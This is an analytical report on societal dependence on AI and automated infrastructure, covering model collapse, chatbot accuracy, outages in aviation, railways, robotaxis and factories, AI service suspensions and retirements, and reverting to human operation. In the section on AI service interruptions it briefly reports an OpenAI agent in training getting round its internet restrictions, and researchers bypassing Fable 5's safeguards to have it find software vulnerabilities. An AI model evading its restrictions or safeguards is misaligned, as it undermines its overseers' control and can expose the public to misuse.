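The critique also points out that nobody has measured how elastic people's effort is, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, where some knowledge survives the collapse. The assumption seems weakest in programming, where an AI agent can run code and learn from the result. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

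An older theory suggests that the process might correct itself. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) builds on Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about people who can either learn first-hand or copy others. As copying spreads, copied answers become outdated and learning first-hand becomes worthwhile again. In Acemoglu's model, a smaller stock of general knowledge makes first-hand learning less worthwhile, because people have less to build on. Both could be right in different fields. A programmer whose AI can't help with a new library has a strong reason to work it out, but a beginner in a field with outdated textbooks may not know where to start.

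*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a second model, which covers how AI pools people's beliefs. In this model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject, which is another drawback of monoculture.

### Models trained on their own output

For a time, the most widely discussed danger was that training on each other's text would ruin models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one, the fact has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round,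 after which later models can't recover it.

The damage was much smaller when the team kept a tenth of the original human text in every round. Later that year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed why, using a simple statistical model. The error grows with every generation if new output replaces the old data, but it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first value if the output is added to the human data. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so a collapse like the one in Shumailov's experiment is unlikely, but that text contains nothing about events that happen after it was written.

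An AI that looks things up may find pages it wrote itself. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this and reports that the AI's answers collapse, even without retraining. An article that a person based on a chatbot's answer could have the same effect, and no AI detector would flag it.

### How often the answers are wrong

In one of the largest independent checks, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the results in October 2025, reporting a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with these services for an audience. The answers date from the middle of 2025, and the developers have since replaced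 the models, so the current rate could be much lower.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with claims already known to be false. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated these claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Many of the prompts were leading or malicious, so the 35% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat false claims in ordinary use. The change still shows that a service can become less reliable while becoming more willing to answer.

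Neither test measured how well the same people would have done without AI, and for many of them the alternative was poor. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new Stack Overflow users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. An AI that answers everyone politely and gets most programming questions right could easily give more people a correct answer than the site ever did. The experiments on web searches and language models suggested that people may learn less from a summary, but many of those asking programming questions only wanted a working program.

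The errors that remain are harder to catch. When somebody posted a wrong answer on Stack Overflow, another programmer could correct it underneath, and later readers saw the correction. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's mistake. Asking a second chatbot is a weak check, because different models often make the same mistakes.

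## Outages in air traffic, railways, robotaxis and factories

People notice within minutes when a country's flights stop, whereas a chatbot's mistake can go unnoticed for months. Outages on that scale usually lead to an inquiry, a hearing or at least a company statement. Readers can often follow them from the first fault to the restart and see what happened to the backup.

### The American ground stop of 13 November 2026

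The longest nationwide halt to American flights since September 2001 began with a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing a copper line there with optical fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the new router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre line had a fault. The fault kept the router from configuring itself properly, but he eventually forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread from the backup copper line across the network.

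The network was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Older routers, dating from between 2001 and 2006 according to CBS News' *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop*, couldn't handle the load. At 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, radar feeds and radio lines began to cut in and out. The failures affected 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic. About 18 minutes after they began, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*, the FAA ordered departing aircraft nationwide to stay on the ground.

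Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that the controllers' backup lines became unreliable along with the main ones. This was a common-cause failure, because the same flood of messages disturbed both. But some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout, and controllers and pilots used them to land about 3,500 aircraft safely. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists ways to communicate even in a complete radio outage, including text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from the control tower. By 7:05 p.m., 827 flights had diverted, 670 of them back to their departure airports.

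L3Harris stopped the flood by blocking network traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed a few weeks earlier was also malfunctioning. Technicians then switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after a stop of about four hours and 20 minutes. Officials say the SMART tool played no part.

Counts of the cancelled flights range from about 9,000 to more than 12,000, mostly because they include different kinds of flight. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* gives the FAA's count of 12,462, of which major airlines cancelled 9,082. The tracking site FlightAware counted 9,132 in early figures. Bedford's estimate of 12,000 includes private aircraft as well as airliners, according to Yancey-Bragg, Garrison and colleagues in *More than 10K flight delayed, cancelled Saturday after FAA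 ground stop*. The FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation. Nearly 7,000 flights had run late the day before.

The disruption lasted much longer than the fault because aircraft and crews had ended the day in the wrong cities. American, Delta and United each cancelled about 20% of their Saturday flights, and JetBlue cancelled 40%, according to Khaleej Times' *Over 7,000 US flights canceled, delayed on Saturday as system recovers* (2026).

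### Who or what was to blame

The companies and officials disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and says it has asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says the router worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked for a software change. The request may have gone to Cisco, which made the older routers and has not commented. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators that the router was sound and that "this was our vendor's error". MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also admitted the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better.

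These accounts can be reconciled. The technician had done this work many times. If one bad installation at a remote radio site can disrupt 17 control centres, the network has a design flaw regardless of who did the work, as Bedford conceded. He also told Congress about a similar router failure in November 2009, after which the FAA introduced safeguards for changes to the network. He considers them ineffective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

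AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation caused chaos when 68 earlier ones had gone smoothly. Sixty-eight successes are too few to show that the risk is low, because even if each installation had a 1% chance of setting off such a flood, 68 in a row would go well about half the time. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, which at that rate would cause about 36 floods. L3Harris says it has done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, which would suggest a much lower risk if the equipment was comparable.

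On the evening of the ground stop, Duffy raised his request for modernisation money from about $30 billion to $50 billion and blamed the age of the system. He was partly right, since it was the old routers that failed, but they had worked for about two decades until L3Harris connected a new one improperly. Replacing them all should eventually remove the weakness, but until then the network will mix old and new equipment, as it did when it failed.

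### Backups that shared the fault

The British air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 shows most clearly how a backup can be useless. It began with a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that passed two navigation points called DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in Normandy. Software at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, had to work out which part of the route lay in British airspace. It confused the two points and produced a route that made no sense. Its designers had programmed it to shut down in such a case to avoid giving controllers false data.

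The backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. The backup would have helped if a disk or a power supply had broken, but it ran the same software and received the same input. A separately written backup might have handled the plan, although separately written programs often fail on the same difficult cases. A simpler solution would have been for the software to set aside any plan it couldn't read and continue processing the others.

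Controllers still had radar and radio, and the system held about four hours of flight data. After that, staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at no more than about 60 an hour instead of around 400. Practice could not have closed that gap, just as it could not make up for the loss of signalling on a busy metro.

Finding the cause took much longer than fixing it. The independent review commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority found that the on-call engineer was at home on a public holiday and took an hour and a half to reach the site. A restart didn't help, because the same flight plan was still waiting to be processed. More than four hours after the failure, NATS contacted the software's manufacturer, whose staff soon identified the problem. The outage disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys, and the review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

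The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before the one that triggered this fault, so NATS engineers had never had the chance to learn what the fault looked like. Bainbridge described a similar problem among operators of plants that rarely go wrong. The people who could diagnose the fault worked for another company, and the fallback plan would have been better if it had told the on-call engineer to phone them at once.

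A synchronised backup protects against a broken machine, but it can also copy errors from the main database. On 11 January 2023, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about an hour and a half after losing the system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways. The FAA traced the failure to contract workers who had accidentally deleted critical files while trying to synchronise the main database with its backup, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

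### Two cut cables in Dallas

A control centre can also lose both its primary and backup communication lines to separate failures. In September 2025, flights at Dallas's two main airports stopped for about five hours. American Airlines said the FAA had told it that two cut fibre cables had taken out both the primary and the secondary data paths for the area's radar, radio and computers. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas* reports that the FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the redundancy worked. The FAA found another way to release flights from their gates, but it was extremely slow. American cancelled more than 530 flights that day. Across all airlines, more than 1,800 flights were disrupted, according to The Standard's *More than 1800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom*.

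A digger can cut a new cable as easily as an old one, so age explains little about the Dallas outage, though the FAA called it a clear example of outdated infrastructure. It would be more useful to know what routes the two cables took and whether anyone had tested what would happen if both failed.

The Philadelphia outage a year later might not have happened if somebody had noticed the cut in the backup line before the main circuit failed. If crews cut a given backup line once every two years on average, and somebody notices and repairs it within a day, the line is unavailable about 0.1% of the time. If the damage goes unnoticed for three months, the line is unavailable about 11% of the time. An automatic test signal on the backup line would do more good than a third line that nobody checks.

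The Standard also reports a milder failure in Denver on the Thursday before the Dallas outage. An automated link between two air traffic facilities stopped working properly, so controllers handed flights over to each other manually. Delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes, but traffic kept moving, which is probably why few people outside Denver heard about the failure. Lists of famous outages leave out most cases in which a fallback worked, just as accident reports leave out most successful takeovers.

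### Trains without radio or power

A radio failure disrupted railways in Germany on 23 June 2026. When a signaller learns of an obstruction, they use radio to stop trains that have already passed the last signal before it. Without radio, a railway may have to hold trains even though the signals and track are in order.

On 8 October 2022, unknown people cut cables in Berlin and in Herne, hundreds of kilometres away, disabling both the German railway's main radio link and its backup. Trains across much of northern Germany stopped for about three hours, even though their drivers still knew how to drive them. Keeping cables far apart reduces the risk that careless digging will cut both, but gives little protection against someone who knows where they run.

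In August 2026 a short power cut hit the Manchester centre of Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure. Network Rail has been replacing more than 800 signal boxes, many of which controlled only a few kilometres of track, with about a dozen large centres. Signallers in a large centre can see a whole region, so they can respond to delays more intelligently than those in scattered boxes. But a power cut at one large centre can also affect far more trains than a power cut at one signal box.

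A disruption can last much longer than the power cut that caused it, because computers have to restart and staff have to check what they show before trains move. In an extreme case in Britain on 9 August 2019, two large generators dropped off the electricity grid after a lightning strike, and the grid's frequency fell sharply. About 60 trains around London shut themselves down to protect their equipment. Drivers restarted about half of them. The others ran a newer software version that drivers couldn't reset, so they had to wait for a technician with a laptop. The grid returned to its normal frequency within about five minutes, but some passengers were stuck for hours.

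In that case, the drivers on both sets of trains had the same training, but a software change prevented them from using it on half the trains. This is easy to mistake for skill loss. A regular drill with the new software would have revealed the problem, but a written test of the drivers' knowledge would not.

### Robotaxis that stopped in the street

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as American drivers are supposed to do. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

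The cars can also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. So many asked at once that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A simple staffing calculation predicts this kind of overload in the fallback. Waymo suspended its service and restarted it the next day.

AI judgement was partly responsible for the motionless taxis seen in videos. The software mostly handled the junctions correctly, but it asked for help in cases that it could perhaps have handled alone, because Waymo had set cautious rules when its fleet was much smaller. A human taxi driver at the same junction would have looked around and gone. The 7,000 crossings are Waymo's own count, and the number doesn't show how many times a car waited too long.

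Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they can proceed more decisively and send fewer requests to remote assistants. That should shorten the queue of requests in the next blackout, but it also removes some of the checks that Waymo had thought prudent. Those checks may have been less useful than they appeared, since a remote assistant in Austin gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus a few weeks later. Waymo could find out by comparing how often assistants correct a car's plan with how often they replace a good plan with a bad one.

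In spring 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan. So many cars stopping together suggests a fault in something they share, such as their software, a mobile network or a central server, but the number alone isn't enough to identify which. The remedy depends on the cause, since adding a second server, for example, would not fix a bad software update.

A halted robotaxi is in a worse position than a halted train. Railway signals keep other trains away from a stopped one, but a car stopped in a live traffic lane is safe only if the drivers behind notice it. It may also block an ambulance. A robotaxi operator therefore needs enough people to reach and move its cars quickly, even on a day when a hundred need moving.

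### A full disk and a cyberattack

Toyota stopped all 14 of its Japanese car plants on 29 August 2023, the day after the British flight-planning failure. According to the company, the servers that process parts orders ran out of disk space after staff reorganised data during routine maintenance on 27 August. The backup ran on the same system and had the same problem, so Toyota couldn't switch to it. Engineers moved the data to a larger server, and the plants reopened on 30 August.

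Toyota holds little stock and has parts delivered shortly before workers fit them. This saves money and storage space, but a plant can't run for long without its ordering system. The stoppage lasted about a day and interrupted roughly a third of Toyota's worldwide production.

Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, stopped production for far longer. It shut down its computer systems at the start of September 2025 to contain a cyberattack, and began a phased restart of production on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the severity of such attacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, most of them suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help the company support its suppliers.

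The factories and robots were undamaged and the workers were available, but the company had no safe way to order parts, tell each production line what to build or register finished cars. Workers couldn't do these jobs on paper anywhere near as fast, because each car needs thousands of parts in the right order and customers choose different combinations.

Jaguar Land Rover was down for more than five weeks and Toyota for one day mostly because Jaguar Land Rover had been attacked. Toyota knew it had run out of disk space and could restart once it had more. After an intrusion, a company has to work out which systems it can still trust, because restoring a backup that the attackers had also reached would let them back in. The estimated damage averages about £50 million a day over the 37 days before the restart began. The true daily figure would be lower, because the estimate also includes losses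 during the slow return to full production.

### Did AI judgement fail?

| Outage | What failed first | Effect on the service | AI judgement at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, January 2023 | A database, through accidental deletion | Departures stopped for about 1.5 hours | No |
| UK airspace, August 2023 | Ordinary software | Flight plans entered by hand, at about 60 an hour | No |
| Toyota, August 2023 | Disk space | 14 plants stopped for about a day | No |
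| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | Computer security | Production stopped for more than five weeks | No |
| Dallas, September 2025 | Two communication cables | Flights stopped for about five hours | No |
| Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025 | City power supply | Waiting cars added to congestion; service suspended until the next day | Partly |
| Baidu in Wuhan, spring 2026 | Something the cars share | More than 100 cars halted | Possibly |
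| German railways, June 2026 | Radio | Trains disrupted | No |
| Network Rail in Manchester, August 2026 | Power supply | Trains disrupted | No |
| Philadelphia, September 2026 | Two communication lines | Flights paused across the region | No |
| US airspace, November 2026 | Router installation | Departures stopped for about 4 hours 20 minutes | No |

AI may have contributed to two of the 11 outages. This is little evidence of how reliable AI is, because only the two taxi services relied on it heavily. But a service can still fail in all the ordinary ways shown in the table, however good its AI becomes. An AI system that directed trains from the Manchester centre would still need electricity, and one that planned British flights would still need a program to pass it the flight plans.

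Three of the outages began with maintenance or an upgrade. Staff were synchronising a database in the first American ground stop, tidying up data at Toyota and installing a router in Arkansas. The work was worth doing in each case, but it seems odd to connect a troublesome router to a national network on a busy Friday afternoon. The FAA now says it will review when such work takes place.

### What a safe stop costs

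Nobody died in the American ground stop, and halting departures looks like the right decision. In the first minutes, officials saw instability at 17 centres and couldn't explain it. With aircraft held on the ground, each landing left controllers with fewer planes to separate on unreliable screens.

Stopping flights also carries risk, because some passengers will drive instead. If 100,000 of them drove 500 miles, two to a car, the cars would cover 25 million miles and have about 0.3 fatal crashes at the usual American rate. A single collision between two airliners could kill several hundred people, so the stop was worthwhile even if it prevented only a very small chance of a collision, although it ruined the plans of a large share of the 1.5 million people due to fly that evening.

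Managers who look only at casualties can overlook the harm outages cause. A safe stop doesn't change the accident statistics, so a railway or an airspace that halts every month can have a perfect safety record even though its users lose the service each time. To know how dependent a service has become, regulators need to record the hours lost and the share of traffic the fallback carried, as well as deaths and injuries.

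Stopping safely also takes preparation, which is often missing when general-purpose AI takes over a job. Railway engineers decided long ago what a signal should do when it fails. An AI agent that loses its connection while changing a timetable may leave some trains on the old version and others on the new one. Someone has to decide beforehand where the agent may stop, how staff will see what it has already changed, and who can restore the old timetable.

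## Interruptions of general-purpose AI services

General-purpose models become unavailable often enough to provide some real trials of the withdrawal test. Equipment may break, a government may order a model off the market, the developer may retire it for a newer one, or a supplier may end a customer's contract. In the table, API means the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

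| Cause | Case | Notice | Length | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | OpenAI's services, 23 July 2026 | None | 6 hours 42 minutes, with a partial recovery in between | Another company's model |
| Suspension | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | About 18 days | An older Claude model |
| Retirement | GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex, October 2026 | About four weeks | Permanent | A newer OpenAI model, or GPT-5.5 through the API |
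| End of a contract | OpenAI's models in the code editor Cursor, November 2026 | 76 days | Permanent unless the companies settle | Other models in Cursor, or a personal API account |

### Technical outages

On 23 July, some users of ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's coding agent Codex got errors from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) traces the fault to network maintenance that went wrong at an infrastructure provider and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Services began to recover at 11:16, but the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server) then disrupted the network again.

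BTW Media counts 18 affected components. Going by the time it gives, OpenAI opened a notice on its status page 52 minutes after the errors began. Until then, customers had to work out for themselves whether the fault was theirs. OpenAI did not name the provider that day, so a customer with a second model couldn't check whether that model ran on the same network. Two days later, a faulty configuration update hit the service that logs users in, and OpenAI reports that the same three products failed for about 85 minutes in total.

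On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the model of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company) went down within about half an hour of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that each fails fairly often but that all three rarely fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which indicates that other companies were relying on the same site. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

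Coincidence is a weak explanation for the overlap. If each company had two serious two-hour outages a month, starting at random times, all three would be down together about once in 460 years. If the outages all fell within the roughly 2,000 working hours a year when engineers make changes and traffic is heaviest, this would happen about once in 24 years. A shared supplier could have caused the overlap, or users could have left one failed chatbot and overloaded the next.

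Having several suppliers gave only partial protection that day. Cursor, which offers models from several companies, still had problems that it blamed on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google confirmed only a partial fault affecting new API keys, so a team with a working Gemini account could probably have carried on.

Most incidents are smaller. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?* cites a monitoring firm that counted more than 100 involving ChatGPT between mid-August and mid-November 2026. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) shows at least one incident open during 54% of hours in June and 1% in August. These percentages don't measure downtime, because an incident can stay open for days over one minor feature.

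Outages can also lock people out of work they have already done. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that on 1 December some users couldn't open earlier conversations and some developers couldn't resume Codex tasks. Another company's model is of limited use to someone whose notes and unfinished work are stored with the service that is down.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

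The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it also says government researchers tested the safeguards and found them very strong.

Fable returned on 1 July. McCann (2026) puts the interruption at 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* and calls the settlement a fragile truce.

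Customers probably lost little, because older Claude models kept working and Fable had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have dismissed staff or rebuilt a service around it. The same order against a model in use for two years would reveal much more about dependence.

Fable also behaved differently when it returned. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it flags harmless coding requests more often, and these are sent to the older Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable in its first three days would have needed to test it again. Anthropic also sells Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which protects against a failed data centre, but buying it that way would not have helped because the order covered every route. The cloud versions were due back after Anthropic's own.

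In late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI similarly said it would pause "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, and tools include web browsers and code, so on a literal reading the pause could have disabled customers' agents, but it seems not to have done so. OpenAI's release notes list a new computer-use feature for customers' agents on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra, which can also operate a computer, on 26 October. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model on sale, kept all its tools throughout.

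### Retired models

Developers also withdraw models that still work. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October for all subscription plans, according to a Russian news report of 17 September, *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию* (Jin, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI pointed users to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Companies using GPT-5.5 through the API could keep it.

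API customers also lose access to models, but later. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists 18 API models for shutdown on 23 July 2026 alone. Two of them have version dates from October 2025, so they lasted less than ten months, whereas railway signalling equipment commonly stays in service for decades.

Customers have to do the work of switching models. When OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, it told customers in its release notes to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. *GPT-5.4 Retires on 31 August* (2026) calls this the third wave of model retirements in Codex that year, and says each one caught out teams that had written a model's name into their automated scripts. Such a script can stop working the day the model is retired, even though its owners had weeks to change one line.

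A developer can bring back a retired model as long as it has kept it. OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work. OpenAI retired it again in February 2026, with 15 days' notice. Business and education customers can turn on a few older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's help pages. In all these cases the developer decides whether a model stays available, and customers can't keep a copy.

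### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also competes with Cursor through Codex, which does much the same job. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the decision turns access to models into "a competitive instrument". It is unclear whether the cut-off took effect on the proposed date.

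Cursor was well placed to cope. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Users who preferred OpenAI's models could connect their own API accounts and pay separately. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that this would not restore autocomplete, background agents and automations, among other features.

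Truell wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). In many countries, an electricity company can't refuse to serve a factory because a rival has bought the factory. AI developers have no such general duty. A company with 95% of its traffic on the lost model would have had the same 76 days.

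### Why a replacement needs fresh testing

When a circuit board in a signalling system fails, a technician can fit an identical one, and the tests done on the old board still count. When an AI model is withdrawn, customers usually have to switch to a different model, which their earlier tests did not cover. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the retired coding models followed specifications exactly, while the newer ones add things and take shortcuts. One complaint can't show which models are better, but this developer's way of working relied on that behaviour, and a newer model's higher benchmark score would not restore it.

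Replacing a model with an equally accurate one can still introduce new errors. If both models get 98% of a company's 500 test cases right and their mistakes are unrelated, the new model will fail on about ten cases that the old one handled correctly. Models share many errors, which would reduce that number, but the company still has to find the new ones. To have a good chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, it would need to test each model on about 2,300 cases. If a person has to mark the new model's answers and spends five minutes on each, the marking would take about five working weeks, which is longer than the notice OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5. A software team with automatic tests might finish in an afternoon.

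ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, tells organisations in *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.5 System Updates and Plans to Retire Older AI Models* to check the replacement against their existing prompts and workflows. At least one public body therefore treats a model's retirement as an operational risk. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, says that a team's project rules, tools and stored memory can tie it to one supplier even if its editor offers several. After a retirement notice, the team has time to test a replacement and adapt its setup. In a sudden outage or suspension, it can safely switch only to a model it has already tested.

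### Few suppliers, and fewer clouds

A failed interlocking stops one railway or part of it, but an outage at one AI supplier may affect a bank's programmers, an airline's help desk and a hospital's office at the same time. Anthropic, for instance, has announced that the services company DXC will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, and that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees.

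The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language-model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These market shares may have changed a good deal since, given that OpenAI's fell from about 50% in 2023. The estimated shares give a value of at least 2,770 on the usual index of concentration, which is the sum of the squared percentages. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

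The cloud computing market that AI services rely on is also concentrated. Synergy Research Group put the market shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 29%, 20% and 13% in the third quarter of 2025. AI services also share suppliers that are easier to overlook. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for many websites, cut off users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. The models themselves still worked, but a customer who paid for both services as a precaution could have lost access to both.

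### Rivals and open-weight models

Still, customers of a failed AI supplier have better alternatives than a railway that loses its signalling. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and users can often switch in minutes for drafting or coding. But these customers may all want to switch at once. If a supplier with 40% of the market failed and all its customers switched, the remaining suppliers would have to handle about 67% more traffic.

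Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so users can run downloaded copies on their own computers, even during an outage or contract dispute at the developer. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable suspension, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the models that matched Fable on the disputed task that had prompted the order. This result covers only that one narrow task.

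Running such a model takes preparation. One with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, so it requires a server with roughly eight high-end AI chips. A company that rents the server only after its supplier fails may end up in the same cloud as the supplier, waiting in a queue with other customers. Smaller models run on an ordinary workstation and may be good enough to answer simple questions on a help line.

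### No known stoppage of a physical service

No loss of a general-purpose model is known to have stopped trains, flights, electricity or water. This is consistent with the known uses of such models, which are mostly in offices, software and answering services. It is only weak evidence of safety, because most of the outages lasted hours, and the longest interruption involved a model that was three days old and had a close substitute.

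The records also don't show what customers had to stop doing, because suppliers report failed requests and affected products instead. User reports are even less reliable. Early on 1 December, a fault at OpenAI affected only the pages where customers check their usage, yet more than 80% of the problem reports at the time concerned ChatGPT. Bank regulators in the European Union may hold better evidence in confidential files, because banks have had to report major IT incidents to them since January 2025, including those that begin at a supplier.

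## Going back to human operation

If a machine proved unsafe or its supplier disappeared, people would have to take back its work for months or years. An outage of a few hours shows only whether the service can be paused briefly, not whether people could run it for that long. Economists and historians have given several reasons to expect a return to human operation to be hard, but some organisations have done it.

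### Why return should be hard

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a technology can become hard to leave just because many others use it. In his model, each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, for example by making spare parts cheaper or mechanics easier to find, an effect economists call increasing returns. Suppose metros choose one after another between driverless trains and trains with drivers, and some would pay €10 million extra to have drivers. Each choice makes the chosen system worth €1 million more to every later buyer. Once driverless metros outnumber the others by more than ten, even metros that prefer drivers will buy driverless trains, and the lead can only grow. A few chance orders at the start may decide which system wins.

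In his 1985 study of the QWERTY keyboard, Paul David identified three things that keep a technology in place: the parts have to fit together, costs fall as use spreads, and people can't easily recover what they have invested, such as the typists' training. A driverless metro has all three. For example, its trains, platform doors and control centre work only with each other, and an operator could recover little of its spending on platform doors by reselling them.

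David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Skill loss fits this dilemma well, because a workforce's manual experience can look much the same for the first five years whether it will last for decades or run out within twenty years.

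Tacit knowledge can also disappear once nobody uses it. Around 2000, American nuclear engineers began refurbishing old warheads and needed more of a classified material called Fogbank. The plant had closed, few records survived and nearly everyone who had made the material had left. The new batches didn't work at first. The engineers eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, without the original workers knowing it. They recovered the process after a delay of about a year and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs.

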